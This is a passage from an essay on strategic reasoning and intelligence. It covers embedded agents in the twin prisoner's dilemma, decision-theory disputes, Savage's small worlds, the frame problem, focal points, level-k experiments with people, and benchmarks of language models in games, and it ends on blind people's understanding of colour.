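The best-known test of this reasoning is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an AI agent plays a single round against what it knows is an exact copy of itself. Under classical game theory, the agent should defect. An embedded agent cooperates because it reasons that its copy will make the same choice, so the only possible payoffs are 2 each if it cooperates and 1 each if it defects.

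The agent need not be certain that it faces a copy. Let *c* be the probability that the other player is a copy, and *q* the probability that a player who isn't a copy cooperates. Then the expected payoffs are:

- for cooperating, 2*c* + (1 − *c*) × 2*q*;
- for defecting, *c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 + 2*q*).

The difference is 2*c* − 1, whatever *q* is, so the agent cooperates if it thinks a copy is more likely than not.

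*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* works through a version in which two identical agents play repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. They care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear punishment later. Suppose each starts out 10% confident that the other is a copy, and thinks that the chance of a different player defecting every time so far halves with each round at first. Both begin by defecting. After three rounds in which both defected, *c* has risen to

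0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8) = 0.47,

and after four rounds it is 0.64. From the fifth round on, both cooperate. If they had started out too doubtful that the other was a copy, they would have defected forever.

The paper introduces the embedded equilibrium to describe such outcomes. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, it allows that if one player's strategy were different, the others' might be too, because the players are related in some way. If the players are unrelated, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, but cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium and not a Nash equilibrium.

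In a subjective equilibrium, each agent does the best it can by its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. In repeated games where players see every move, embedded agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective equilibrium. If they all have the same beliefs, play also comes close to an embedded equilibrium. But when the rewards and rules are unknown, subjective equilibrium rules out very little, because any set of deterministic strategies qualifies, given suitable beliefs about what would happen if an agent departed from them.

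### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists, who judge an action by what it causes, reject cooperation with a copy. The agent's move has no effect on the copy's, since both move at once and neither can see the other. Whatever the copy does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. Cooperating would be evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but they think choosing an action for that reason confuses evidence with influence. If a gene caused both a love of chess and heart disease, enjoying chess would be a sign of heart disease, but giving up chess wouldn't prevent it. The philosopher David Lewis, a prominent defender of causal decision theory, argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma raises the same problem.

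Evidential decision theorists, who choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken, reply that causal reasoners who meet their copies get 1 each, while evidential reasoners get 2. A causal theorist can answer that the evidential reasoners are lucky to face copies that cooperate, and that each would have received 3 by defecting.

Both sides expect the copies to make the same move, but they disagree about what to hold fixed when considering a move the agent won't make. Once an agent that predicts itself is certain that it will cooperate, "what the copy does if I defect" is a question about an event with zero probability. To avoid this problem, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives mutual defection a tiny probability, *ε*, and mutual cooperation the rest. The copy then defects if the agent does, so defecting remains worse than cooperating as *ε* shrinks to zero.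 But if the tiny probability goes instead to the case where the agent defects and the copy cooperates, defecting is worth 3, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The predicted behavior is the same in both versions, so it can't settle the dispute about what to hold fixed.

The paper's two practical reasons for taking the evidential side aren't decisive either. The first is that evidential reasoning opens up new ways for agents to cooperate, which makes it attractive but doesn't show that it is correct. The second is that today's AI models estimate what usually goes with an action and can't easily separate that from what the action causes. A better reason is that similarities between agents are real, and agents should take them into account when predicting each other. But a causal theorist can accept this about predictions and still defect.

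Cooperation with a copy doesn't prove that an agent sees itself as part of the world. The paper describes an ordinary agent that comes to believe its surroundings copy its moves. This agent also cooperates, because it wrongly thinks that its cooperation causes the other's. An observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell it from an agent that does see itself as part of the world.

### Part of the world, but without a body

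The solutions to the grain of truth problem create a difficulty for anyone who wants intelligence to be independent of every environment, because an agent can predict others like itself consistently only if the worlds it considers can contain such agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also puts the agent itself in those worlds.

Being part of a world in this sense requires much less than having a body. A "universe" in the theory is a rule that gives the probability of each sequence of actions and observations. It doesn't need to include space, limbs or anything that could wear out. The definition of these agents doesn't give them fragile parts, like those of Orseau and Ring's agent in the Game of Life, or require them to finish thinking before the world changes. They aren't computable, and according to the paper, practical approximations, such as neural networks, will probably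 lose the grain of truth.

The similarity between copies does not depend on their hardware. Two agents can run the same program on different computers, or a robot and a trading program could separately arrive at the same way of bargaining. Each agent would still have reason to treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

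## Where the players, moves and payoffs come from

One objection to the strategic view is that most of the intelligence goes into producing the table of players, moves and payoffs, and game theorists start when that table is finished. Before Holmes could calculate any odds, he had to notice Moriarty on the platform, guess that he would hire a special train, and see that only two stations mattered. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had to decide that Holmes's escape would be half as bad for Moriarty as Holmes's death would be good. After that, two short equations were enough to calculate the odds. Kurzweil's chess program also starts after this work is done, because the programmer supplies the list of legal moves.

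### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) saw this limit in his own theory, which is the usual foundation for expected utility when nobody knows the true probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, he described a man who is making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten:

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
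|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The man can add anything that is missing. If he doesn't know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, he can split each column in two. If he wonders what to do about breakfast after a disaster, he can split the first row into "have toast" and "take the family to a restaurant".

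In the extreme form of the approach Savage called "Look before you leap", a person would consider every possible state of the world and choose one plan for the rest of their life. Savage thought this "utterly ridiculous", and doubted that anyone could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People instead cut the full situation, or grand world, down to a small world that is simple enough to examine completely before acting. Savage couldn't give a general rule for choosing small worlds and suspected that it depended on judgement and experience.

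In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2017) explains why Savage kept his theory to small worlds. Its axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent. To make them consistent, she has to ask what she would believe after each thing she might learn, then adjust her gut feelings until the answers fit together. She can do this for six eggs but not for financial markets, where something she hadn't thought to list eventually happens. Binmore accepts using the theory for games because a game is a small world "almost by definition". But this concedes the objection, since somebody has to make the world small before the theory can be used.

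Even the outcomes must be defined carefully. In another of Savage's examples, a person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If owning either item counts as the outcome, the person's preference reverses when they learn that there is no water nearby, which violates one of Savage's axioms. He therefore treated the purchases as acts, with outcomes such as a refreshing swim, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim.

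A badly chosen small world can also be hard to detect from within it. Savage imagined a man, Jones, who would value a convertible more if he could take a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose Jones thinks the holiday is 50% likely, and the car is worth 3 to him if he goes and 1 if he stays home. A ticket that wins the car only if he goes is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and one that wins it only if he stays is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Anyone who treats the car as a fixed prize will infer from these values that Jones considers the holiday 75% likely. His choices among such tickets are sensible and can satisfy every axiom, but the 75% would mislead someone deciding whether to sell him travel insurance. Savage found a condition that rules out such errors, but admitted that checking it seemed to require knowing far too much about the grand world.

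In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) concludes that people construct small worlds and that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy. The analysis compares a real decision with a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and the comparison is sometimes poor.

### The robot, the battery and the bomb

Researchers in artificial intelligence ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to make robots plan. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrates it with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb:

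1. The robot sees that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this, but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along.
2. The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes.
3. A third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still adding to its list of things to ignore when the bomb goes off.

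The frame problem is how an agent can take account of what matters without first examining everything that doesn't. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrower puzzle about how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* considers that puzzle more or less solved. It quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor on the broader problem, which he posed by asking how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun to act.

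Deeper search doesn't fix an incomplete list of consequences. A minimax program whose list leaves out the bomb will pull the wagon every time, however many moves it looks ahead.

Dreyfus used the problem against the idea of intelligence as calculation. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* never mentions it by name, but Dennett thinks many of the book's complaints are indirectly about it. According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Dreyfus traced the problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. On this view, the robot has to search its stored facts for the relevant ones because its designers separated those facts from the situations that made them relevant. Dreyfus's expert driver doesn't have to search, because she sees the road in terms of how to respond to it.

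Dennett replies that anyone who wants to explain how people think faces the problem. He can make himself a midnight snack without noticing any planning. But if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned, he would have left it alone, so his brain must use that sort of information somehow. Saying that an expert simply sees what matters describes the ability without explaining it.

Both have a point, and neither point requires a body. Today's language models readily infer that the bomb will leave the room with the battery, although nobody programmed them with a rule about wagons. Training on an enormous amount of text taught them what usually matters. Dreyfus was right that listing facts and rules was a poor way to get this ability, but systems without bodies have acquired a good deal of it through learning.

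### Meeting a stranger in New York

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling found a gap in game theory. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Both succeed if they choose the same place and time. Suppose there are 100 plausible places and 24 possible hours. Each of the 2,400 combinations is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to be there can't do better than to go there too. All have the same payoff, so the players can't use payoffs to choose between them, and if they chose at random they would meet on average once in 2,400 tries. Further recursion doesn't help, because "I'll go where he expects me to go" doesn't specify a place.

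A large share of Schelling's respondents chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, and noon was the most popular time. He explained the choice of station in a 2005 interview with Region Focus, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Many respondents were Yale students. Most male students in New England then attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, so couples needed somewhere to meet, and the clock at Grand Central was a common choice.

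Schelling called an option a focal point if it stands out enough for each person to expect the other to expect it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) wrote that finding one may depend on "imagination more than on logic". In one of several such games he tried on small groups, three players called A, B and C each wrote those letters in some order and won money only if all three lists matched. The player whose letter came first won the largest prize. ABC was chosen by 9 of 12 A players, 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players, although B and C would have won more by matching on another order. At those rates, three players would all write ABC about 55% of the time, while random lists would match only 3% of the time.

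Another pair of games shows how much the payoffs leave out. When two people had to divide $100 by writing down claims that added up to no more than the total, 36 out of 40 claimed $50. In Schelling's tax problem, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must pay $25 between them, and if their offers fall short, each pays the full $25. Apart from the amount, this is the same game, because it is equivalent to charging each person $25 and letting them divide a $25 refund if they can agree. But 7 out of 10 people with the lower income offered $10, and 5 out of 6 with the higher income offered $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. Those details didn't change the payoffs, so a theorist who had only the payoffs couldn't have predicted the change in offers.

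Later experiments were more careful than these informal tests. In 1994 the economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked one group to give any answer to a series of questions, and rewarded another group for matching an unknown partner. Asked for a day of the year, about 6% of the first group chose Christmas Day, compared with 44% of the second. The most popular number was 7 in the first group and 1 in the second, where 40% chose it. So people who want to match reason about each other rather than simply giving their own favourite, but they need common knowledge of calendars and numbers to reason from.

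A shared culture therefore does for people some of what a shared reflective oracle does for idealised agents. People can learn some of that culture by reading. A student could have chosen Grand Central after reading about it in novels, and so could a language model. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models (2026)* tests more than 20 models on games of this kind and compares their choices with people's.

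### Players who see different games

Hypergames drop the assumption, made so far, that the players agree about what game they are in. In a hypergame, each player has a perceptual game, which is the game as that player sees it (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025, *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*). A hypergame can also include the game that one player thinks another sees, and so on.

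Suppose Holmes has secretly paid the guard to stop the train at Chatham, well before Canterbury. Moriarty still sees a choice between two stations, so he uses the same odds as before. Holmes gets off at Chatham and his chance of death falls from 48% to zero. Moriarty could reason through a thousand levels of "he thinks that I think" without ever considering Chatham.

If the guard has also told Moriarty, and Holmes doesn't know this, Holmes gets off at Chatham as before and finds Moriarty waiting for him. Holmes is right about the stations but wrong about what Moriarty knows about them. Recursion can lead a player to ask what game the opponent sees, but the player needs evidence to answer, such as information from the guard.

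Players can misread a game even when nothing is hidden from them. With only two players, "guess two-thirds of the average" is much simpler than usual, because the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 30, the target is 16.7, which is closer to 20. A player who guesses 0 therefore can't lose. In an earlier experiment that Trencsenyi and colleagues use for comparison, only about 10% of students and 36% of professionals with expert knowledge of game theory chose 0. None of the four language models they tested, all from 2024, ever did. They suspect that the models had learned from the many studies with more than two players, where 0 is not an obvious choice, and if so, the models were solving that version of the game instead of the one they were given.

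### Learning the game

One reply is that an agent can learn the game as well as play it. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, is the best-known example. AlphaZero used the rules of chess to work out what each move would lead to. MuZero instead used a network trained to predict what planning needs, such as the reward and the value of the resulting position, and searched through those predictions. It reached AlphaZero's level at Go, chess and shogi, and did very well at 57 Atari video games. A recursive planner can therefore learn how moves lead to results without being given the rules. But MuZero's programmers still gave it a list of possible actions and a score to maximise, and built the search for board games around two players taking turns.

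A more ambitious answer is to start with beliefs broad enough to cover every game in advance. AIXI gives some weight to every computable world, and the players that Wyeth and colleagues describe can approach best responses without knowing the game at first. Binmore objects that theories that begin from complete ignorance take the list of possible states for granted, and he asks how someone who knows nothing about which states are likely could be sure the list is right. Hutter's list is harder to fault than most, since it leaves out only worlds that no computer could simulate, but the weights still depend on an arbitrary reference machine. AIXI also does without a small world only because it has unlimited computing power, so it does what Savage thought ridiculous for a person to attempt.

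Economists have a different defence, which is that utility was never meant to explain preferences. In Binmore's account, someone who chooses consistently behaves as though she were maximising expected utility, and the utilities summarise her choices. This is a good defence of economics, but it doesn't help anyone who wants strategy to explain intelligence, because utilities that only summarise an agent's choices can't explain how the agent came to make them.

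### What the missing part requires

The gap is real, but most of it can be filled without a body. A system can learn moves and their consequences by trial and error, as MuZero did. Knowing what is relevant, or what will stand out to a stranger, takes long exposure to a particular world, but text can provide much of that exposure. An environment is harder to do without. Grand Central is a focal point because of what New Yorkers and students used to do there, and reasoning from the payoffs would not reveal that.

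Learning can't do everything either, because a learner with no starting assumptions wouldn't know what to learn from its experience. Dennett accepts that some knowledge must be innate, though he thinks almost no particular piece of knowledge has to be. Evolution supplied people's starting assumptions, and programmers can supply a machine's.

The argument that intelligence needs a body is strongest on payoffs, because something has to make a result count as a reward. In animals the body does this, but a programmer can also do it by writing a scoring rule, as MuZero's programmers did. Enactivists would say that the goals then belong to the programmer, which matters if intelligence includes choosing one's own goals.

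## How deeply people and language models reason about each other

A player who knows what game it is in can reason about the other players, and experiments can measure how many steps that reasoning takes. If intelligence is strategic recursion, capable players should follow "he thinks that I think" for many steps when doing so helps them, but most people stop after one or two. Language models can follow the chain for ten steps when told how deep to go, but they often use a different approach when they have to judge an opponent from its past moves.

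### One or two steps

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the best-known test of how deeply people reason about each other, using the game "guess two-thirds of the average". Groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) a round, and saw all the guesses after each round. In the first round, the average guess was 36.7, and nobody chose the equilibrium, 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, which are one and two steps of reasoning from a starting point of 50. At most one in ten guesses went further.

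Guesses fell in later rounds mostly because players started from a lower average, rather than because they reasoned more deeply. Nagel measured each new guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50. After an average of 30, for example, one step leads to 20 and two steps lead to 13.3. On this measure, two steps remained the most common depth in every later round. Some players did go deeper, as the share of guesses at three steps or more rose from 19% in the second round to 33% in the fourth.

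A simpler rule explains most of the changes. Suppose the last average was 30 and a player guessed 24, but 15 would have won. The player didn't cut far enough below the old average, so next time they cut by a larger fraction. This rule correctly predicted the direction of about 73% of adjustments, and players can follow it without considering what anyone else is thinking. A group can therefore move towards an equilibrium even if hardly any of its members have worked it out.

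In *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) made each step of reasoning as easy as they could. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The obvious starting point is 20, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. Almost all subjects showed at most three levels of reasoning, which means asking for 17 or more.

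Equilibrium play goes lower. Asking for 20 always pays 20, so in a mixed equilibrium asking for 19 must be worth 20 on average too:

19 + 20 × P(20) = 20, which gives P(20) = 5%.

The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Half of all requests should therefore be for 15 or 16.

In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found that repeating the game hardly changed how people played. Time pressure brought their choices closer to equilibrium, though perhaps by coincidence. People presumably don't reason more deeply when rushed, so choices close to equilibrium are poor evidence of deep reasoning.

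These estimates depend on what one assumes about a player who doesn't reason about others. In 2015 the economist Terri Kneeland avoided that assumption by using ring games. Four players sit in a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and their neighbour's. Player 4 has one choice that is best whatever anyone else does. Kneeland compared two games that differed only in Player 4's payoffs, which changed that best choice. Player 3 has a reason to react only if they expect Player 4 to be rational. Player 2 has a reason to react only if they also expect Player 3 to think that way, and so on round the ring. Kneeland classed 93% of subjects as rational, of whom some went further: 71% of all subjects also believed that others were rational, 44% went one step beyond that, and 22% reached the greatest depth the game could measure.

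Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, discuss a betting game that makes the missing steps easy to see. One of four equally likely states, A to D, is the true one. Anna learns only whether it is one of A and B or one of C and D. Ben learns whether it is A, D, or one of B and C. If both agree to bet, one pays the other:

| Player | What they know | Result of a bet | Share who bet |
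|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | A | Loses 32 | 0% |
| Anna | A or B | Wins 32 in A, loses 28 in B | 77% |
| Ben | B or C | Wins 28 in B, loses 20 in C | 83% |
| Anna | C or D | Wins 20 in C, loses 16 in D | 53% |
| Ben | D | Wins 16 | 100% |

Ben will never bet in A. So when Anna knows that the state is A or B, he would accept her bet only in B, where she loses, and she should refuse. If she does, then when Ben knows that the state is B or C, she could bet with him only in C, where he loses, so he should refuse too. By the same reasoning, Anna should refuse when she knows that the state is C or D. No bet should take place, yet 77% of the people in Anna's position missed even the first of these inferences.

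Camerer and his co-authors fitted their model to nearly 100 games. The model assumes that each further step of reasoning strains working memory, so fewer people take it. An average of about 1.5 steps fits many of the games. With that average, the model predicts that 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take four or more.

### Shallow choices and shallow thinkers

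These estimates may understate how deeply people can reason, since a deep thinker who expects others to stop early can also make a middling guess. In 2016 the economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta built a model that separates how far someone can reason from how far they expect their opponent to reason. People in the model keep thinking as long as the next step seems worth the effort, then choose based on their view of the opponent. In experiments with a version of the 11–20 game, Alaoui and Penta changed the payoffs and what subjects believed about their opponents. Subjects' choices shifted in the directions the model predicted, so a choice alone doesn't reveal the limit of someone's ability.

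In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) measured people's beliefs about how others play by asking one group to predict how another had played. People often expected a few players to be naive and others to respond well to them. A shallow guess can therefore be a sensible response to a realistic forecast of how others will play.

Beliefs about other players don't explain every shallow choice. In the betting game, people in Anna's position could have expected Ben to bet carelessly in state A, but nobody in Ben's position actually bet carelessly there. Effort also matters. In a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, Camerer and colleagues estimated that players took about twice as many steps of reasoning when the prize was four times as large. Asking people to write down what they expect others to choose also sometimes leads to deeper reasoning.

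If depth were a good measure of general intelligence, able people should reach the greatest depths. These are estimates for different groups who played "guess two-thirds of the average":

| Group | Average guess | Estimated average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |
| Students at Caltech, a leading science university | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers who chose to enter a contest | 23.0 | 3.0 |
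| Investment portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| American high school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Company chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Caltech's board | 42.6 | 0.5 |

Mathematical skill and training in this kind of problem seem to help a great deal. Chief executives and university board members are unlikely to be much less intelligent than high school students, so depth in this game probably measures familiarity with this type of puzzle, and interest in it, as much as general ability.

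### Ten steps when the depth is given

Researchers who test language models on such games face two extra problems. The models' training data may include discussions of the famous games, and in some games two different depths of reasoning lead to the same move. Suppose two players claim shares of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player claims the remaining three, and a level-2 player claims seven, so a claim of seven could come from level 0 or level 2.

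In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) therefore designed four games in which almost every depth of reasoning up to 10 leads to a different move. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Stronger models exist, so the results are a lower bound on what language models can do.

In three of the games, nearly every step changes the move by the same amount, so a model could find the tenth move by continuing a series. The fourth game prevents this. Five players in a ring each choose a number from 1 to 20 and earn that amount. A player earns 10 more for being exactly 3 below the left-hand neighbour, and 3 more for being exactly 7 above the right-hand one. From a starting point of 20, the best replies are 17, 14 and 11. The next is 18, which is 7 above 11 and earns 18 + 3 = 21, while continuing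 the series would give 8, which earns 8 + 10 = 18. The moves after that are 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

In one condition the instructions conveyed the opponent's level. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to judge the opponent from those. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models. The past moves came from opponents who made relatively few mistakes:

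| Game | Level given | Level inferred from moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which both bidders pay | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a prize of 20 | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the instructions specified the level of reasoning, every model except Claude scored at least 71% in every game. Two of them reached about 86% in the ring game, which they couldn't have done simply by extending a series. This is good evidence that language models can recurse deeply, well beyond the one or two steps at which most people stop in experiments. But above level 3, the instructions also described level 0 and explained that each level responds to the one below, so the models could follow a procedure without having to work out anyone's thinking for themselves.

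Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in each of these tests, though at least 91% of its answers were within one level of the right one. It worked out each best reply correctly, but beyond level 4 it tended to stop one step too soon. The wording changed at the same point, from descriptions such as "a deeply strategic thinker" to numbered levels, so Claude may have misread what the number referred to rather than reached a limit. It did worse than two open models small enough to run on a single workstation, so depth in this test doesn't simply follow general ability.

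### Responding to what an opponent does

The marking explains much of why scores were lower in the second condition, so the low scores don't necessarily show a failure to infer how opponents think. Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as correct only if it was the best reply to the opponent's ideal move. But the simulated opponents made mistakes, small ones more often than large ones, so that answer wasn't always the best reply to how they actually played.

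In the division game, each player demands part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand receives 80% of it and the other receives nothing. A level-5 opponent's ideal demand is 15, so the answer marked correct is 14, which undercuts it. But under the study's formula, this opponent demands 15 only about half the time and usually demands a little less otherwise. Demanding 14 against it earns 5.5 on average, while demanding 12 earns 8.4.

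In the auction, the marked reply to a level-5 opponent is a bid of 6, which earns 3.0 on average, but a bid of 7 earns 3.9. The models matched the marked bid in only 10% to 18% of auctions but were within one level of it in 78% to 90%. Players who respond well to an imperfect opponent would produce roughly this pattern. The models may have had a simpler reason for bidding higher, but their low scores don't show that they played badly.

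Zhang and Sarkar also found that models scored higher when their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about them. Claude wrote this in only 6% of trials, but its accuracy was 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. Thinking about the other player may help, but the gap is also partly due to the scoring, since the answer marked correct assumes the opponent is a perfect recursive reasoner.

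### Trends, habits and wording

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* tests more directly whether models reason about others or continue patterns. Fifty agents running on GPT-5 each decide whether to join a public project. An agent that joins receives its private value, plus a bonus for each participant, minus an announced cost. If the bonus is 0.25 and the cost is 32, agents with values of at least 26 join in equilibrium. An agent with a value of exactly 26 expects 24 participants, including itself, so it expects to earn 26 + (24 × 0.25) − 32 = 0 and is indifferent.

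This answer depends only on the current cost, so perfect reasoners among other perfect reasoners could ignore the past. With a low bonus and steadily rising costs, three rounds of history cut the typical distance from equilibrium from 6.2 participants to 0.8. With a bonus of 0.75, which makes others' choices matter more, the distance fell from 11.1 to 5.6. With the same larger bonus but costs that jumped between high and low, it fell only from 18.7 to 14.2. The paper concludes that the agents were mainly extrapolating trends.

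The results are less clear-cut than that. In another sequence without a steady trend, three rounds of history reduced the distance to equilibrium from 17.2 to 3.3 with the low bonus. Agents that see no history should respond to a given cost in the same way whatever the order, yet with the low bonus their distance was 6.2 for rising costs and 15.9 for one of the jumping sequences. Something other than the use of history must have differed between these runs. Agents without history were also far from equilibrium, so the number who had joined before was relevant evidence for an agent to use.

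Faulty measurement can create the appearance of strategy. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their own study of seven models and 1,855 games. A limit on answer length had left some models with no room to reply after their reasoning, and the software had silently filled in moves for them. In a bluffing game, 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 answers were empty. The first version of the paper had reported that bluffing converged on the equilibrium rate, but the filled-in moves, which were never bluffs, had pulled the average down, and the equilibrium rate used for comparison was also wrong.

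In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have at least that much, and the other player can challenge the claim. Among valid answers, the models' bluffing rates with numbers of 3 or less ranged from 11% to 73%, compared with a corrected equilibrium rate of 67%. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted its other choices at least as well as any equilibrium theory Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried, so bluffing here looks more like a habit than the result of a calculation. A plainer description of the same rules raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

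Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found similar rigidity in Qwen 2.5, an older family of small models. In a game of repeated contributions to a shared fund, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens each round, while the models' stayed level or rose. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost never cut its contribution in a known final round. Teo concludes that these models recall a strategy for a type of game rather than work one out as they play.

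Depth of reasoning didn't rise steadily with model size either. In the guessing game, guesses mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, but the model with 32 billion always guessed 44.4. These results don't carry over to stronger systems. Teo cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people, and a benchmark in which models did stop cooperating in the last round.

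### How much depth pays

Deeper reasoning doesn't always produce a better guess. When the average guess is 37, the winning number is about 25. A model that guesses 18 has probably reasoned further than most of the people, but a person who guesses 22 would beat it. The theoretically perfect guess of 0 would do even worse than 18.

Camerer and colleagues measured this more widely by calculating how much more people would have earned if they had chosen the best response to a theory's forecast of the other players. Across five sets of experiments, acting on forecasts from their model of limited reasoning would have gained people between 17% and 71% of the extra earnings available to someone who knew exactly how often others made each choice. Acting on forecasts that everyone would play the equilibrium would have gained them at most 39%, and in one set it would have earned them less than their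 own judgement did.

Equilibrium play makes more sense in two-player games of pure conflict, such as Holmes's, where it guarantees a minimum expected payoff. Choosing 0 in a large guessing game offers no such protection.

Simulations also suggest that the benefit of recursion shrinks after the first few levels. In 2013 Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij had artificial agents with different orders of theory of mind play four competitive games. Agents that considered their opponent's point of view clearly beat those that didn't. Agents that also considered the opponent's view of them did better still, but a third order added much less. In the model by Camerer and colleagues, players who reason through many steps all hold nearly the same beliefs about everyone else, so one more step barely changes what they do.

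Groups can even come close to equilibrium when few of their members reason deeply. Suppose many people decide at once whether to enter a market with room for 30% of them. Entering pays 1 if there is room for everyone who enters and 0 if there isn't, while staying out pays 0.5. With an average of 1.5 steps, the cognitive hierarchy model works out like this:

- Players who take no steps make up 22% of the group, and half of them enter.
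- One-step players expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out.
- Two-step players expect only 20% to enter, because they think the one-step players will stay out. They make up 25% of the group, and all of them enter.
- Deeper players expect too many entrants and stay out.

About 36% enter in total, close to the 30% that equilibrium predicts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran a similar experiment and wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." In the model, a mixture of shallow players who partly correct for each other is enough to produce this result.

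A player has to know something about the other players to choose the right depth of reasoning. Given the averages in the table of groups, the winning guess would be about 25 among the chief executives, 15 among the newspaper readers and 13 among the game theorists. The rules are the same for all three groups, so a player can't work out the winning number from the rules alone.

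## What can be learned and done without ordinary bodily experience

To predict people, a strategist has to know something about how they think, and much of what people think about is what they have seen and handled. If a strategist could learn about these things only by having the same experiences, one without a body would be bad at predicting people. Psychologists have tested whether such learning requires experience by studying people who lack one kind of bodily experience, such as sight or the use of arms. Language models are a more extreme case because they lack almost all bodily experience.

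### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a person born blind understand colour. Such a person might learn to call marigolds yellow but think the word described their texture.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into groups of animals that look alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and 0.35 for colour.

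The low figure for colour helps to explain the other two. Blind participants seem to have worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. They gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds, for example. This method fails for colour because nothing else about flamingos and pigs suggests that both are pink. If blind participants had learned mainly by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour, not worst, because sighted participants found it by far the easiest to put into words.

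Blind people can understand how colour works. In *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color* (Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues, 2019), 20 blind adults were less likely than 20 sighted ones to know that bananas are yellow. But both groups made the same judgements, even for unfamiliar objects, about whether two objects of one type would share a colour, as two bananas usually do and two cars often don't. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher on this work, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

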